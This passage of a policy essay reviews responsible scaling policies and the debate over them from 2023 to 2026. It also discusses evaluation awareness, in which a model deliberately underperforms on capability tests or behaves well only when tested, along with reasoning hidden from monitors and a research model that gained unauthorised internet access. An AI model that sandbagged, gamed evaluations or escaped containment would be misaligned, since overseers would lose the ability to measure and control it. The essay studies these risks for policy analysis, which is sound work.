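Models have also become harder to test because they increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that this undermines the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all tie decisions to test-based thresholds. A model that recognises a capability evaluation might deliberately do badly, though fine-tuning gives testers some defence against this. In a safety evaluation, it might simply behave well, and fine-tuning doesn't help with that, as Hubinger explained in July 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists both dangers among the limits of its analysis: the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often,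 than the company believes. The report adds that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, so the continuity that Hubinger relied on in 2023 is still an assumption.

Testers can look for signs of such recognition in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

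### What the case for safety rests on

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried, or that it would not try. The commenter thought that moderately strong arguments of both kinds could together be enough if the evidence for them was independent. They also thought that good arguments that a model would not try were still far off, and that arguments from inability would probably fail for models well beyond human ability. For systems at around human level, the commenter hoped that precautions against uncooperative models could support "barely acceptable" arguments, with perhaps a 1% to 5% chance of doom per year.

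Anthropic has since tried to make both arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers. In the longer argument of the August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

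METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In the commenter's terms, the case for low risk still depended mostly on the argument that the models could not cause a catastrophe, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

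Aguirre had wanted companies to prove safety to outsiders before they continued. METR's reviews did not meet that condition, because they came out in October and November 2026 and covered models that Anthropic already had in July. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and their conclusions did not change. For the study of AI research, METR had much better access and could publish its overall conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check most of the basis for METR's conclusions.

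Understanding-based evaluations were supposed to take over once models' limited capabilities no longer guaranteed safety. The influential 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warned that the risk of misalignment might be intractable to evaluate, though misuse might be easier. The researchers best placed to show that misalignment can be evaluated have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has been difficult, and it now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within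 18 months.

This makes Hubinger's test harder to pass, since he expected developers to pass it by making enough progress in mechanistic interpretability. But he asked only for enough understanding to rule out dangers such as deception, which may not require explaining every part of a model. Anthropic's team has had some success in translating a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor also does a different job from the evaluation Hubinger wanted. It may catch a model misbehaving, but a regulator would still need a way to judge whether the developer understands the model well enough to trust a monitor that finds nothing.

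Under Hubinger's plan, if a test is missing, developers should not scale any model that might be able to take over. But they still depend on capability evaluations to recognise such a model.

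## Whether voluntary policies bind companies and lead to law

A test can stop a developer only if the developer, or a government with power over it, acts on the result. By the end of October 2023, several people had published views on the value of a company's voluntary promise to do so.

### The dispute of late 2023

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where ARC Evals began, had been refining and promoting RSPs. He thought a very good RSP, carried out well, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He still expected a lot of risk to remain, and thought it fair to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

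Christiano did not think RSPs could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would properly oversee the rest. He supported them partly because he expected them to make regulation easier, by showing officials what precautions companies already took and by getting people used to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. He would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. One commenter did expect that, and argued that a government enforcing a framework designed by Anthropic would create a feeling of safety and neglect better-established methods.

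Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had also been helping to get RSPs adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on more capable models, better algorithms and the most useful chips, possibly for decades. He was less sure about a partial pause. He thought an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, but that one based on executive orders, with patchy enforcement and a good chance of repeal, would be bad. He liked RSPs because people who thought the risks distant or manageable could still agree that some conditions would justify a pause, without having to agree that only those conditions would.

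Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who wanted a stop, thought this kind of pragmatism had become dishonest. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but said much more in public about their support for RSPs. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and that it makes it harder for others to call for a stop openly. They pointed to Dario Amodei's podcast remarks, where he used Anthropic's policy to present a pause as the extreme position, and said they kept hearing the same framing in conversation.

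A commenter replied that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not hide their preference. Another commenter asked whether most people at the AI companies even held the belief they were accused of hiding. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Christiano for his silence, but he wrote in a post published at about the same time that pausing immediately would be the safest course in an ideal world. Karnofsky was just as open. The complaint is stronger against ARC Evals' original description of RSPs as a middle ground, which gave readers little sign that some of the main advocates of RSPs would have preferred a pause.

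In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2023) attacked the policies themselves, comparing them with practice in other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy had no such number. It called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, so if one occurred, nobody could tell whether the company had managed it badly or been unlucky. Campos had asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew about ASL-3 systems, and their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction ran from several times 1% up to 5%. Guesses from a few acquaintances are poor evidence about the risk, but they show how much people can disagree about a danger described as "unlikely".

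Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", ARC Evals' suggestion that a company might keep scaling in some situations because less careful rivals were doing so. Every company thinks it is one of the careful ones, so any of them could use the clause. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

Hubinger found the post frustrating because he agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. He thought the main disagreement was over whether putting them into law would make it easier to pass stronger laws later. Campos feared that governments would adopt a weak version and then run out of time to fix it. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to create new opportunities for legislation in quick succession.

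Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, that an RSP could be either a company's honest forecast of its own decisions or a promise that binds it. A company that expects to be held to its word will promise little, and an honest forecast has to change when the company changes its mind. This problem became more important later. Habryka suggested calling the policies "Conditional Pause Commitments". Companies would state when they would stop and resume, and others could criticise those conditions. Greenblatt also preferred this name, but thought it left out the protections, which help determine whether a pause is needed.

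Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 tests and some specific ASL-4 protections within two years, provided no model had triggered ASL-3 by then. Habryka roughly agreed, but he worried about the other 40%, in which the policy would have won Anthropic support and reduced the pressure on it without Anthropic publishing what it had promised. The forecast was never properly tested, because Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections about five months before the two years were up. By then it had defined the ASL-4 thresholds but given little detail about the protections.

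### What became of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic changed its position on pausing and on competitors with each major version of its policy.

| Version | If protections are not ready | If competitors go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses scaling, delays new models, or both | Other companies' dangerous models do not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous; exception for extreme emergencies |
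| 2.0, October 2024 | Crossing a threshold still implies a pause or slowdown | Anthropic may lower its required protections if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones; it must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must compare its risks and protections with competitors' and explain what it did to encourage regulation |

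GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives Anthropic's two main reasons for the last change. The first was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

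Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained that people generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to have such security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something just as drastic. He did not think the company had judged its models unreasonably, but he had felt enormous pressure to find that they lacked those capabilities.

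Karnofsky also argued that a pause by one company would probably not alarm anyone else. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still could not make a compelling case that the risk was high, or show that it was low. Karnofsky expected to stay in this "grey zone" for a long time. He thought pausing then would look like crying wolf and would help rivals recruit and raise money.

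The old policy had still changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments, each with other priorities, to work together on stopping people from tricking the company's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He was describing his own project, but the example is specific and plausible. It also suggests that the policy's influence was limited. Those protections were difficult to build but did not require the company to stop, and Anthropic changed the requirements that it thought it could meet only by stopping.

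Habryka considered this a broken promise. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said Anthropic would pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers. He had always thought that level of security unachievable. He also quoted Hubinger, who had once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what the policy's conditions were, not claiming that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later and then shares them.

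Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought Anthropic had broken important promises, though he gave it credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it. He recalled that Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause. A prediction market Habryka set up on the question stood at about 0% by April 2026. But neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thought the company should pause just because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

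Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, as its defenders could point out. But people who asked what would make Anthropic pause wanted to know how it would behave in the future, and a rule that the company could rewrite when it became too burdensome gave them little basis for predicting that.

Karnofsky said in an interview, apparently 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that RSPs had never been meant to make one company pause while others carried on. A reader of Hubinger's essay later quoted him in the comments beneath it. The reader thought Hubinger had blurred the difference between RSPs as voluntary commitments and as regulation, and that the world had mostly got only voluntary commitments. Karnofsky's account fits ARC Evals' original proposal, which he had helped to develop and which included the clause that Campos disliked. It fits Anthropic's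 first policy less well, because under that policy other companies' recklessness was not an excuse. Advocates also differed in their aims, and Christiano had valued Anthropic's policy partly because it made a pause more likely.

The reader who proposed correcting Hubinger's title at the start of 2025, apparently Greenblatt, had also doubted the rest of the plan. Greenblatt thought 80% of companies were unlikely to adopt reasonable RSPs in time if powerful AI came soon, and that the US might not make RSPs law even if they did. The European Union had passed the closest thing to such a law but had limited leverage over American companies.

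A year later, in the discussion of version 3.0, Hubinger wrote that people should now give less weight to the case for RSPs, because it depended heavily on their becoming regulation and this was "extremely unlikely to happen". He described the new version as relying on transparency instead. In the same discussion a commenter, again apparently Greenblatt, told Habryka that Habryka's views on RSPs had held up better than the commenter's own.

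The early results of the new approach are mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its roadmap goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system's performance with that of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. This is the kind of ambitious but achievable target that Karnofsky wanted, but meeting it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a target required it to stop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now thinks policies on releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of development.

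### How much of the policies became law

Other companies followed Anthropic. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. About a dozen had published frameworks by the end of 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Mowshowitz counts the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks among the successes of Anthropic's policy, along with the later California and New York laws based on the idea.

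California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these laws sets a capability level at which a developer must stop.

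The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Karnofsky thinks policymakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, and care enormously about not slowing the industry down. Hubinger had relied on the first point when he predicted that governments would make the reckless minority of companies match the careful majority. His theory worked for frameworks and reports, which many companies were already producing. It could not work for pauses, because no company had made a practice of pausing.

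Habryka concluded that campaigners should have asked for rules with immediate effect, such as making developers liable for harm or halting the construction of data centres. He estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into plans built on conditional commitments, though others in the discussion thought he had exaggerated. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political appetite for slowing AI immediately. In 2023 he had written that the world would pause at once if it were up to him, but with hindsight he thought a global pause that year would have been worse than one at about the point implied by Anthropic's first policy, because researchers would have lost chances to learn about alignment for almost no reduction in risk.

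### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Developers paused in 2026, though not quite as Hubinger had described. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing the containment. It could also halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

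The September pause resembled a conditional pause in that OpenAI stopped in response to a danger and tightened its protections. But an RSP is supposed to detect a dangerous capability before anything goes wrong, and OpenAI stopped after an incident. OpenAI also decided itself when to resume.

Anthropic followed with a delay of its own on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. The delay applied to the model's release, which is easier to postpone than training. Investors do not seem to have been worried, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Mowshowitz had promised in April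 to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay accompanied by a rise in the share price probably does not meet that condition.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without really arguing for it.

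Amodei wants to slow AI development, and his proposals go well beyond the state laws. He would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. He also proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

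The power to block training is close to the second step of Hubinger's plan, because a government would decide whether a dangerous run could go ahead. The waiting period, by contrast, would end after a set time whether or not anyone had shown that the next step was safe. This is much like a fixed six-month pause, except that it would restart after each large jump in capability.
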